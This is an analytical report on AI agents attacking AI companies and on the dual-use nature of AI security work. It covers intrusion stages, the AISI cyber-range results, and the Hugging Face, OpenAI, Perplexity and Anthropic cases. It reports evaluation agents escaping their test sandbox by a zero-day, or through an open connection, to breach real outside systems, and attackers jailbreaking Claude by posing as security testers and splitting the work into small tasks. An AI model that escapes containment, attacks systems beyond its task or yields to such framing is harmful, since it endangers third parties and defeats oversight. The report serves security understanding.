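# AI-enabled cyberattacks on AI companies and the dual-use problem of AI for security work

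## What the problem is and the terms it needs

An AI-enabled cyberattack is a break-in to a computer system in which an AI model does some or most of the work that a human hacker would otherwise do. At first the models mainly gave advice, or wrote text and code for a person to use. Since 2025 attackers have also run them as agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, reads the result and picks the next step, so it can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one.

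AI agents have broken into companies that build or host AI. In July 2026 they got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and in October a security startup's agents reached business systems at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Defenders at these companies need the same skill, because the usual way to secure software is to find its flaws before an attacker does. A model is cyber-capable if it can find or exploit software flaws, or run parts of an intrusion, at or above the level of a skilled professional. When an AI company decides whether its model may do this work, the decision applies to both a hospital's security team and an extortion gang.

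It is hard to say how often AI-enabled attacks happen. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. The AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. Semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks accounted for none of the 27 cases in 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025, and 79 of 177 so far in 2026. These are counts of published reports, and 201 of them rest on a single publisher. The rise in the total may partly reflect growing interest among the people who write such reports. The shift toward autonomy is harder to explain that way, although autonomous attacks may be more likely to be reported because they make better stories.

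### The run-up

Four events matter most. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that was the first documented large-scale attack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, *Fortune*, 2025). On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release; the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws across every major operating system and web browser (Konrad, *Anthropic Is Warning About Future Cyber Risks*, 2026). On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that AI agents had carried out from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own. On 26 October 2026, the startup Cathedral said that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026).

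AI systems' ability to find software flaws had been growing since at least 2024. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, Chris Meserole argued that the abilities of the newest models "should not have come as a surprise". Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI developers. In 2024 an agent in a US government contest found and fixed one flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley used the models then available to find 15 previously unknown flaws in published code, and an agent at Google found about 20. Thousands followed in the spring of 2026. The counts come from different projects with different budgets, so they show a rise but not a reliable rate, though the last increase still looks sudden.

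### The parts of an intrusion

An attacker who wants a mid-sized company's customer records usually starts with reconnaissance, which means learning what the company exposes to the outside, including its websites and login pages, the software behind them, the names of its staff, and the code its programmers have published. Much of this information is public, and gathering it takes more patience than ingenuity.

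The next stage is first entry, when the attacker gains a foothold inside. One common way in is a credential, a password, key or digital token that gives its holder access to a computer. People leave credentials in old files and published code, and an attacker who finds one can log in. The other common way in is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to. An exploit is code or a sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability. The software's maker can fix a vulnerability with a patch, a change to the program, but the patch protects only the machines that have it installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Even a company that installs every patch on the day it comes out is open to zero-days, so it needs further layers of defence.

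The first foothold often gives the attacker little access. It may be a junior employee's account, or a program with permission to do a single job. The attacker therefore tries to gain more privileges, which are rights to read, change and run things on that machine, up to those of its administrator. With these the attacker can often collect more credentials and use them for lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. Lateral movement is how the attacker reaches the customer records, which are probably on a machine that nobody can reach directly from the internet.

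Last, the attacker copies the data out of the network. At this point, some attackers lock the company's files and demand payment, or leave a hidden way back in. The order of these steps can vary. An intruder who moves to a new machine may have to repeat reconnaissance and gain privileges again there, and one who starts with an administrator's password can skip half the steps.

Dividing an attack into stages is useful because a defender can stop the whole attempt by interrupting any necessary stage, and because it helps describe how much of an attack an AI has done. Meserole reported that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used agents for reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and taking data. Those are nearly all the stages, but the list combines many operations, so it does not show that any one group had an agent that could complete every stage in sequence.

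### Weights and safeguards

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without its maker's controls. Most of the leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can see what people ask for, refuse some requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose maker has published the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it without going through a company.

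Safeguards are the measures a company uses to stop its model from helping with harmful requests: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking accounts. They work only while the model stays on the company's machines, or while whoever runs a copy chooses to leave them in place. Stealing a cyber-capable model's weights would therefore be more serious than stealing salary lists, because the thief could use the model's cyber skills without any safeguards.

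### Dual use

A tool or request is dual-use if it serves both defence and attack. For example, suppose a volunteer maintains a free program for opening image files, and a stranger writes that a specially made image can take control of it. The volunteer has had such messages before, and some were wrong. If the stranger attaches a working exploit, the volunteer can run it on a spare machine, see that the bug is real and start on a patch. A thief who got the same exploit before the patch was released could use it on anyone who has the program.

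AI has raised the demand for such proof because it produces reports faster than people can check them. The news site Techzine reported that Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read) with Mythos Preview, which produced 23,019 findings. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms checked 1,752 findings and confirmed 90.6 percent as real. That is a good rate, but maintainers would still lose time on about one report in ten. After validating a finding, Anthropic (2026) notifies the maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before it publishes the details. During that time, a few people have information that attackers could use.

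The benefit to defenders is still large. According to Techzine, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found two Firefox versions earlier. An attacker with the same model could have looked for the same flaws.

Hiding one's traces mostly helps an intruder, and writing a patch mostly helps the software's owner. Finding a flaw and showing that it can be exploited can help either, and most of the argument about access concerns this kind of work. Anthropic calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and says it is still trying to reduce how many ordinary secure-coding requests they block by mistake.

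A finer filter would help with only some of those mistakes, because a request often doesn't show who is asking, who owns the system or how the answer will be used, and these are what distinguish a defender from an attacker. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* that the people behind the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude to help by presenting the work as a legitimate security test. If it had been one, much of the same work would have helped the targets.

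### Three kinds of case

News coverage tends to group three different kinds of events as "AI hacking": people directing an AI to attack, testers using AI with the target's permission, and, in a few cases, agents attacking real systems although nobody intended it. Anyone estimating the size of the threat has to separate these, because they are evidence for different things.

Only attacks that people direct can show what hostile people choose to do with AI. One such attack targeted Perplexity, an AI company, in late October and early November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), an agent used more than 40 throwaway accounts over about two weeks to look for credentials that would have given its operator the use of two of the latest AI models. It did not get in, but related attacks reportedly obtained cloud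 credentials at two other companies. The case shows intent clearly enough, and it shows that access to AI has become worth stealing. Most of the detail about how good the defences were comes from Perplexity, which has a strong interest in publicising an attack that failed.

Some of these attacks are more likely to become public than others. In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks that used AI agents. Four had succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, as The Hacker News reported in *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These figures don't give a reliable success rate, because victims have to investigate a break-in but can mistake a failed attempt for ordinary internet traffic. Stealthy attacks are probably missing from the record too, since investigators can best reconstruct attacks that leave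 many traces. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) describes an attack of this more visible kind. Google's analysts found that the tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left plenty of traces.

Authorised testing leaves a different kind of uncertainty. Companies hire penetration testers, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, and many run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. A test can show that a route into a company exists and that an agent can find it, but not whether any criminal has found it or would have reached the end unnoticed. Testers also have their own interests. Cathedral sells security and investors have valued it at $1.4 billion, as Tangermann noted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026), so a dramatic finding helps its business,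 while Anthropic benefits from a modest one.

The parties can even disagree about whether a test was permitted. Chowdhary described Cathedral's work as a test under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme. Anthropic says Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The case still counts as a test because Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic, but it is borderline.

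The unintended attacks happened during AI companies' own evaluations, in which a developer gives a model hacking exercises to measure its ability. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had compromised the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April 2026, according to McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that staff had accidentally left open, and treated what they found there as part of the exercise. The Record reported that OpenAI's models, by contrast, used a zero-day to escape their isolated test environment and then picked Hugging Face as a useful target.

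McKerchar argued that the break-in at Hugging Face was more about containment than about attackers, and that the outcome of such events still depends on familiar security practice. That is right about blame and remedy, but the events are also some of the best evidence about capability, because no skilled human was steering the agents towards those particular victims and the systems they entered were real ones with real defences. The events provide no evidence about motive. Anthropic's review, unlike the other evidence, gives the number of attempts as well as the number of incidents. Its rate of three in 141,006 measures how rarely containment failed in one company's tests, though, and someone who deliberately pointed the same models at a victim should expect to succeed far more often.

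During an intrusion, the people who have to stop it may be unable to tell which kind it is. Hugging Face had already reported the July break-in to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face had rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials, as it would have had to do after a malicious break-in.

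## How AI shortens each stage of an attack

An AI agent saves an attacker time mainly by doing many steps faster than a person can and by starting each step as soon as the last one ends, at any hour. Attackers save more time when several agents work at once and share what they find.

Two real operations show this in some detail. The first is the 2025 espionage campaign. Most public information about it comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The second is a ransomware attack, in which a criminal breaks in and then demands payment. Unit 42, the team at the security company Palo Alto Networks that companies call after a break-in, describes its investigation in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*.

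### What changes at each stage

In reconnaissance, AI mainly increases the number of targets an attacker can study. The attackers in the 2025 campaign chose the organisations and gave them to Claude, which examined several in parallel, kept a separate record for each, and catalogued hundreds of services on their networks. A human team would need many more hours or staff to study thirty organisations, whereas an attacker with agents can run more copies and pay for the computing. This probably matters most to organisations that were previously not worth a week of a skilled hacker's time.

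Agents speed up the first break-in because they can write and test exploits, which means repeatedly trying something, reading the error and changing a line. In one attack sequence Anthropic describes, Claude scanned a target, found a vulnerability, wrote an exploit and checked that it worked, then used it to get in and started looking around inside. Claude's share took one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. The same ability also shortens the time between a flaw's publication and the first attacks on it.

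Once inside, an intruder needs credentials. In the ransomware case, agents searched the company's code for passwords and tokens that programmers had left in it. Some of these let the attacker into the system where the company stored its secrets and take master administrator credentials from it. Simple search programs have long been able to find text that looks like a password, but working out which systems each credential opens takes longer. In the 2025 campaign, Claude did that too, trying stolen credentials on one system after another and recording which gave access to what.

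Lateral movement used to involve a lot of waiting, because a person had to read pages of output from hacking tools, decide what to do next, and stop to sleep. The agents that Unit 42 investigated read the raw output themselves and continued immediately. They shared results through structured text files, so one agent could use a password soon after another had found it. The 2025 attackers kept similar files, which let them resume work after an interruption or hand it to a different operator.

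In the last stage, taking the data, attackers also have to work out what the stolen data is worth. Anthropic gives an example in which Claude entered a database with stolen credentials, copied the account records, picked out the accounts with the most privileges, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. This took Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. In the ransomware case, the agents also set up several separate ways back into the network, which people find tedious to maintain and test. At the attacker's direction, they left the victim an 80-page audit of its own security.

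Speed did not help with everything. The ransomware attacker tried to plant hidden access in the files the company uses to build its cloud systems, but failed because the company had locked those files against unapproved changes. Such a lock works equally well however fast the intruder moves, whereas most defences depend on somebody noticing the intrusion in time.

### The race between attacker and defender

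For those defences, an intrusion succeeds when:

attacker's total time < time to detect + time to respond

Timing starts at the attacker's first action that the defender could notice, which is usually the first entry. Detection ends when a person or program recognises an intrusion. The response ends when the intruder can no longer act because the defender has cancelled the stolen credentials or disconnected the affected machines. Cleaning up afterwards can take weeks, but it is not counted in the response time.

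Unit 42 puts the ransomware intrusion at less than 10 hours and estimates that people would have needed around two weeks, or 336 hours. If the victim needs 24 hours to notice an intruder and 12 more to shut the intruder out, it would stop human attackers about 300 hours before they finished. The agents would finish more than 26 hours before the same victim could shut them out. To stop them, the victim would have to cut its 36-hour response time by more than 70 percent.

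The 10-hour figure is more reliable than the two-week one. Investigators reconstructed the 10 hours from a real break-in, whereas the two weeks is their estimate of how long the same attack would have taken several coordinated human teams. If the estimate means two working weeks of eight-hour days, the agents cut 80 hours of work to 10, an eightfold reduction. In calendar time, the reduction is more than thirtyfold. Calendar time is the right measure of how long defenders have to respond, because it includes nights.

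It is also unclear how much the AI did. Part of the evidence is what the attacker claimed during the ransom negotiations, and an extortionist has reasons to sound formidable. Unit 42 also found parallel calls to several AI models, files that agents used to pass information, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. This is good evidence of heavy AI use, but it doesn't establish that the agents worked alone. Unit 42's own diagram shows the human setting the objectives and making the consequential decisions. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so its framing calls for some caution. The methods were ordinary, as eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) noted, and the attacker did not need a new zero-day.

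Some intrusions are much faster than this one. Business Today, citing Unit 42's yearly review of its cases, reported that the fastest attackers now steal data within 72 minutes of first entry. That is four times as fast as a year earlier, which implies they then took nearly five hours. A defender who needs 36 hours to respond, or even two, would be too late to stop the theft. But these are the fastest cases, so they don't show how long a typical attack takes, and Unit 42 attributes the speed to automation in general as well as AI.

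An attacker who speeds up may also be easier to detect. Unit 42 tells defenders to look for signs such as sudden bursts of requests, many simultaneous logins, and rapid switching between failed and successful attempts. If these signs exposed the agents after two hours, and an automatic response took one more, the 10-hour intrusion would fail. The attacker could slow the agents down until they looked like ordinary staff, but would lose some of the time saved.

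Whether defenders can use this depends on how fast they can act on an alarm. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expected attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep pace. One likely reason is that a mistake by a defender's agent can do serious harm, such as shutting down a working hospital system, whereas an attacker's agent that guesses wrong has usually lost only a few minutes.

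### Steps left to a person

Any step that still needs a human limits how much time AI can save. Suppose an intrusion takes skilled people 100 hours, and agents can do the work that fills 90 of those hours. If the agents work ten times as fast as people, their part takes 9 hours and the whole job takes 19. If they work a hundred times as fast, the whole job takes 10.9 hours. However fast the agents are, the job cannot take less than the 10 hours that people still need, so the total speed-up cannot exceed a factor of ten. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

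In the 2025 campaign, people approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and decided what data to take. In its summary of the case, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign and that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

That percentage measures effort during the operation, but Amdahl's law requires the hours that people cannot hand over to AI, so the percentage does not show that attackers could go at most five to ten times faster. The timings in Anthropic's two worked examples are more useful. Together they come to 3 to 10 hours for Claude and 7 to 30 minutes for the operator, so people accounted for about a twentieth of the working time or less. A faster model would therefore still save a lot of time.

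But those minutes include only the time an operator spends at the keyboard. An agent that finishes at two in the morning may have to wait until nine for approval. Six waits of five hours each would extend 10 hours of agent work to 40, and the defender who needs 36 hours would finish first. An attacker can avoid these waits by keeping someone on shift around the clock or by letting the agents proceed without approval.

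The second option was risky in 2025 because Claude made things up. Anthropic said Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as secret. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle shrinks as models become more reliable.

### How well the 2025 account holds up

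The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them. Most of the attempts seem to have failed despite the attackers' speed, though access to a few large companies may be enough for a spy agency.

When the report came out, Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers objected, among other things, that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other companies could use to look for the same intruders. Without them, outsiders could not check the report's account or do much with it. The complaint is fair, and the report gives no reason for the omission.

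Beaumont also said that the attackers invented nothing new. Anthropic agrees about the tools, reporting that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that penetration testers already use, and built software to connect them to Claude. Anthropic concludes that this makes the case more worrying, since less skilled groups could assemble the same parts. Beaumont and Anthropic can both be right, because a defender who could already detect these tools should still detect them when an agent runs them, but will encounter them more often and have less time to respond.

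Another researcher, Dan Tentler, found it hard to believe that attackers got a model to comply so often when it refuses or frustrates ordinary users. According to the report, the attackers did this by passing the work off as a security test and splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

The numbers are the weakest part of Anthropic's report. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 percent figure from the pace and volume of activity, and did not publish the data behind it. The summary first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected this the day after publication to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still faster than anyone can type, but ordinary scanning software has sent traffic at higher rates for decades. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since the report recommends AI for defence.

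The exact share of the work that AI did in 2025 remains uncertain. But Anthropic's broader claim, that agents could do most of the hands-on work of a real intrusion, now looks considerably stronger because of the ransomware case and later tests by others.

### Measurements on test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, runs the most careful public tests. The smaller of its two kinds of test is a self-contained puzzle in which the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

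The larger tests, called cyber ranges, are whole simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

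Small failure rates compound over a long chain of steps. If a model had one try at each step and got it right 90 percent of the time, it would complete all 32 steps only about 3 percent of the time. Finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of about 96 percent per step, and finishing 6 times in 10 about 98 percent. This calculation simplifies real runs, where models can retry and some steps are much harder than others. But it helps explain why models seemed unable to carry out whole attacks for a long time, and then could do it fairly often soon afterwards.

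AISI also tracks the trend with a set of smaller tests. It has a figure for how long a human expert would take on each task, and it calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes, which is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the model takes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains.

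Two other groups have found similar rates. Results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus tested models against ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Because Lyptus used a success rate of 50 percent, its task lengths can't be compared with AISI's, though its doubling time roughly can.

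These estimates are less certain than a figure like 4.7 suggests. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. It also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, which keeps the comparison consistent but understates what the models can do. The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The larger problem is that the test has become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI can tell that it was above the trend but not by how much.

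Models have also been completing more of the ranges. A later version of Mythos Preview, with the same name and no new release, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed. AISI then built a series of harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the result for the hardest one so far.

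| Test network | Model | Complete runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
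| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a technical report by AISI, describes tests of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in this one, and security experts reviewed the design. Both models still found a way in without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that such progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

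The newer model was also much faster. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. In the median case, the defender from the earlier example, who needs 36 hours, would have stopped GPT-6 Astra with more than six hours left but, after one model update, would have been more than 20 hours too late.

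That comparison assumes that someone is watching the network, but nobody was in these tests. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team monitoring the network and responding. The tests therefore measure only the attacker's side of the inequality. They don't show whether the models would have stayed hidden for 15 hours, or how much longer they would have taken if they had tried to stay hidden.

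Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits of the test. A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test measured their ability to move through a network more than their ability to break into one. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI had cut off internet access, which a real attacker would have. It had also tested the models without the safeguards that apply to the public versions, so an ordinary customer should not expect the same help. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right for the models' skill, but the results set neither a floor nor a ceiling on their chances against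 a well-staffed security team.

Senator Mark Warner's account of Mythos does not fill this gap, and it adds very little to the evidence from Zero Energy. Warner has described how fast the model worked against classified US systems in an authorised test. Such systems presumably have people guarding them, but Warner was passing on what others had said about a secret exercise. Outsiders cannot check what access the model had at the start, whether anyone was trying to stop it, or what counted as getting in, and without those details the reported speed means little. The account is a reason to want a published test with active defenders.

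Early evidence from real networks is less dramatic than the test results. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed hacking frameworks designed for authorised testing, which attackers were combining with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. For now, most attackers with agents seem to be doing familiar things faster and more cheaply, and an organisation that has fixed its familiar weaknesses is still fairly well protected against them. The original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy came from newer models than most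 criminals can use freely.

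## What attackers want from an AI company and how they get in

Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's test networks, simulated a company whose research was worth stealing. Different attackers want different things from a real AI company. A rival developer would want the training methods, a spy agency might prefer the customers' conversations, and a criminal gang can make money from a password the day it steals it.

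### What is worth stealing

Model weights are the product of a training run that takes a developer months and a great deal of computing power. A thief who copies the weights skips all of that. The thief still needs specialised chips to run a large model, and the stolen copy falls behind as the developer releases newer models.

Training methods and source code keep their value longer than weights because a developer can reuse a good method on the next model. However, only someone with the chips and staff to train a model can use them. They are also harder to protect than weights, since the people developing them have to discuss them. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 that a hacker had got into its internal messaging systems and learned details of its technology. The public found out more than a year later, when the New York Times reported it, according to Fortune (2024).

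Users give chatbots their contracts, unreleased code and medical questions, so an intruder who reads the conversations at one AI company may learn the secrets of thousands of people and other companies.

Attackers want credentials because some lead deeper into the company's systems and others let them use expensive models, which is what Perplexity's attacker was after. Anyone using a stolen account is also taking computing power that someone else pays for. Cheap access to models already has buyers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a grey market in which proxy services resell American models at a fraction of the official price, passing on requests for customers who can't or won't use an official account.

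The newest asset is a list of vulnerabilities that a company's own models have found and nobody has fixed. Mythos found thousands of zero-days, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD (The Next Web, 2026). A thief who copied such a list would get the results of the search without the model. The list would also be easy to smuggle out because it is a few text files, while a large model's weights fill many disks. Its value falls with every patch, so a thief would have to use it quickly or keep stealing new versions.

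An intruder can reach these things through software the company wrote, software it bought, or open-source code inside either. The company also gives some access to outside evaluators, employees and every customer who uses its models.

### From a user forum to OpenAI's code

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July got in through its data-processing system. A test at OpenAI the same summer began with a less important system, a forum where customers ask each other for help. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that three researchers at Hacktron, a startup that sells security tools, used Claude to get from a flaw in the forum's software to an internal OpenAI code repository in less than 72 hours. They were working within a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026).

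The forum runs on open-source software that relies on a separate open-source program to process uploaded pictures. That program had a serious flaw. Deutscher (2026) explained in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that the program's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the makers of the forum software had not adopted the fix. Hacktron used the flaw to take control of the forum's server.

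The next weakness was in OpenAI's own single sign-on system, which lets a person use one account for several services. It gave the researchers access to the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, and to their accounts on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Some of those people worked at OpenAI, and one employee's Codex account had access to the company's private code. To prove they had got in, the researchers used that account to propose a harmless change to the code. They avoided looking at anything sensitive. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the code repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets".

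So a public help forum led to some of OpenAI's most valuable information in a few steps. The steps are all ordinary. Companies often run outdated components and share logins between systems. The coding tool is a more recent addition. It needs to read and change code to be useful, and whoever takes over the employee's account gets that access too.

AI made a clear difference here. Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw, but the researchers could not get it to build an exploit that worked reliably against the standard forum software. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and they had a working exploit overnight. A company that had judged the flaw too hard to exploit would have been right one day and wrong the next. (Deutscher places these events in late June. Hacktron's own account, which Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes,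 gives 25 July.)

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid Hacktron $6,500. Hacktron also got a great deal of publicity. A rival developer would presumably pay far more to see the same repository, so bug bounties this small depend on testers who are honest or who value publicity more than money.

The flaw in the picture program also exposed dozens of other large online services. An attacker who finds one flaw in an open-source component can use it on everyone who has the same code, and each of them has to install the fix separately. AI companies are adding more shared code. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open-source standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems, and many companies have since built software on it. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026)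 reports that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in such software. Five that they had made public had fixes by late November, but many of those they had reported privately did not. In controlled experiments, the researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. They did not report a breach of Anthropic. Their work shows that attackers could use such flaws, but does not establish whether anyone has used them against an AI company.

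### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

Cathedral entered Anthropic's internal systems through business software bought from other companies. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded the startup only months before. The most detailed account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post's reading of a draft of Cathedral's report.

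Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under the company's bug bounty. According to Anthropic's spokesperson, Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. It then turned to the commercial tools that Anthropic and many other companies use for administration and sales, and its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours.

The 12-hour figure therefore leaves out the days of failed attempts. Those days are good evidence about the quality of Anthropic's own code, or at least about how well it resisted Cathedral's agents. That resistance did little to protect Anthropic, since an attacker needs only one way in and can keep looking until it finds one. A real attacker would also have risked discovery during those days, and nobody has said whether Anthropic noticed the failed attempts.

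Cathedral says its agents reached Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic confirms that the researchers got into a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which contained some business contact details of customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic says the agents did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

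Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It also switched off the affected products until their makers confirmed a fix, informed federal officials, and found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. This response was faster than that of the defender in the earlier example, who took 36 hours, but it was too slow to keep the agents from reaching the salary data and the Slack conversations.

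In its draft, Cathedral called the test a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software had been enough to endanger the infrastructure of a very advanced organisation. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings mean for national security.

Cathedral's agents did not reach the systems on which Anthropic builds and runs its models, so the test doesn't show that a weakness in sales software puts those systems in danger. It also doesn't show that they were safe, because the agents may have stopped when Anthropic cut them off or because Cathedral held them back, and a hostile intruder would have had no reason to hold back. Anthropic's list of what the agents missed is reassuring about weights and customers, but the Slack conversations are a real loss. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 took the same kind of material.

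Besides rule-breaking, Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not truthfully disclosing everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. It also notified the makers of the flawed products and has kept their names private for security reasons. As Chowdhary noted, nobody independent has settled the dispute.

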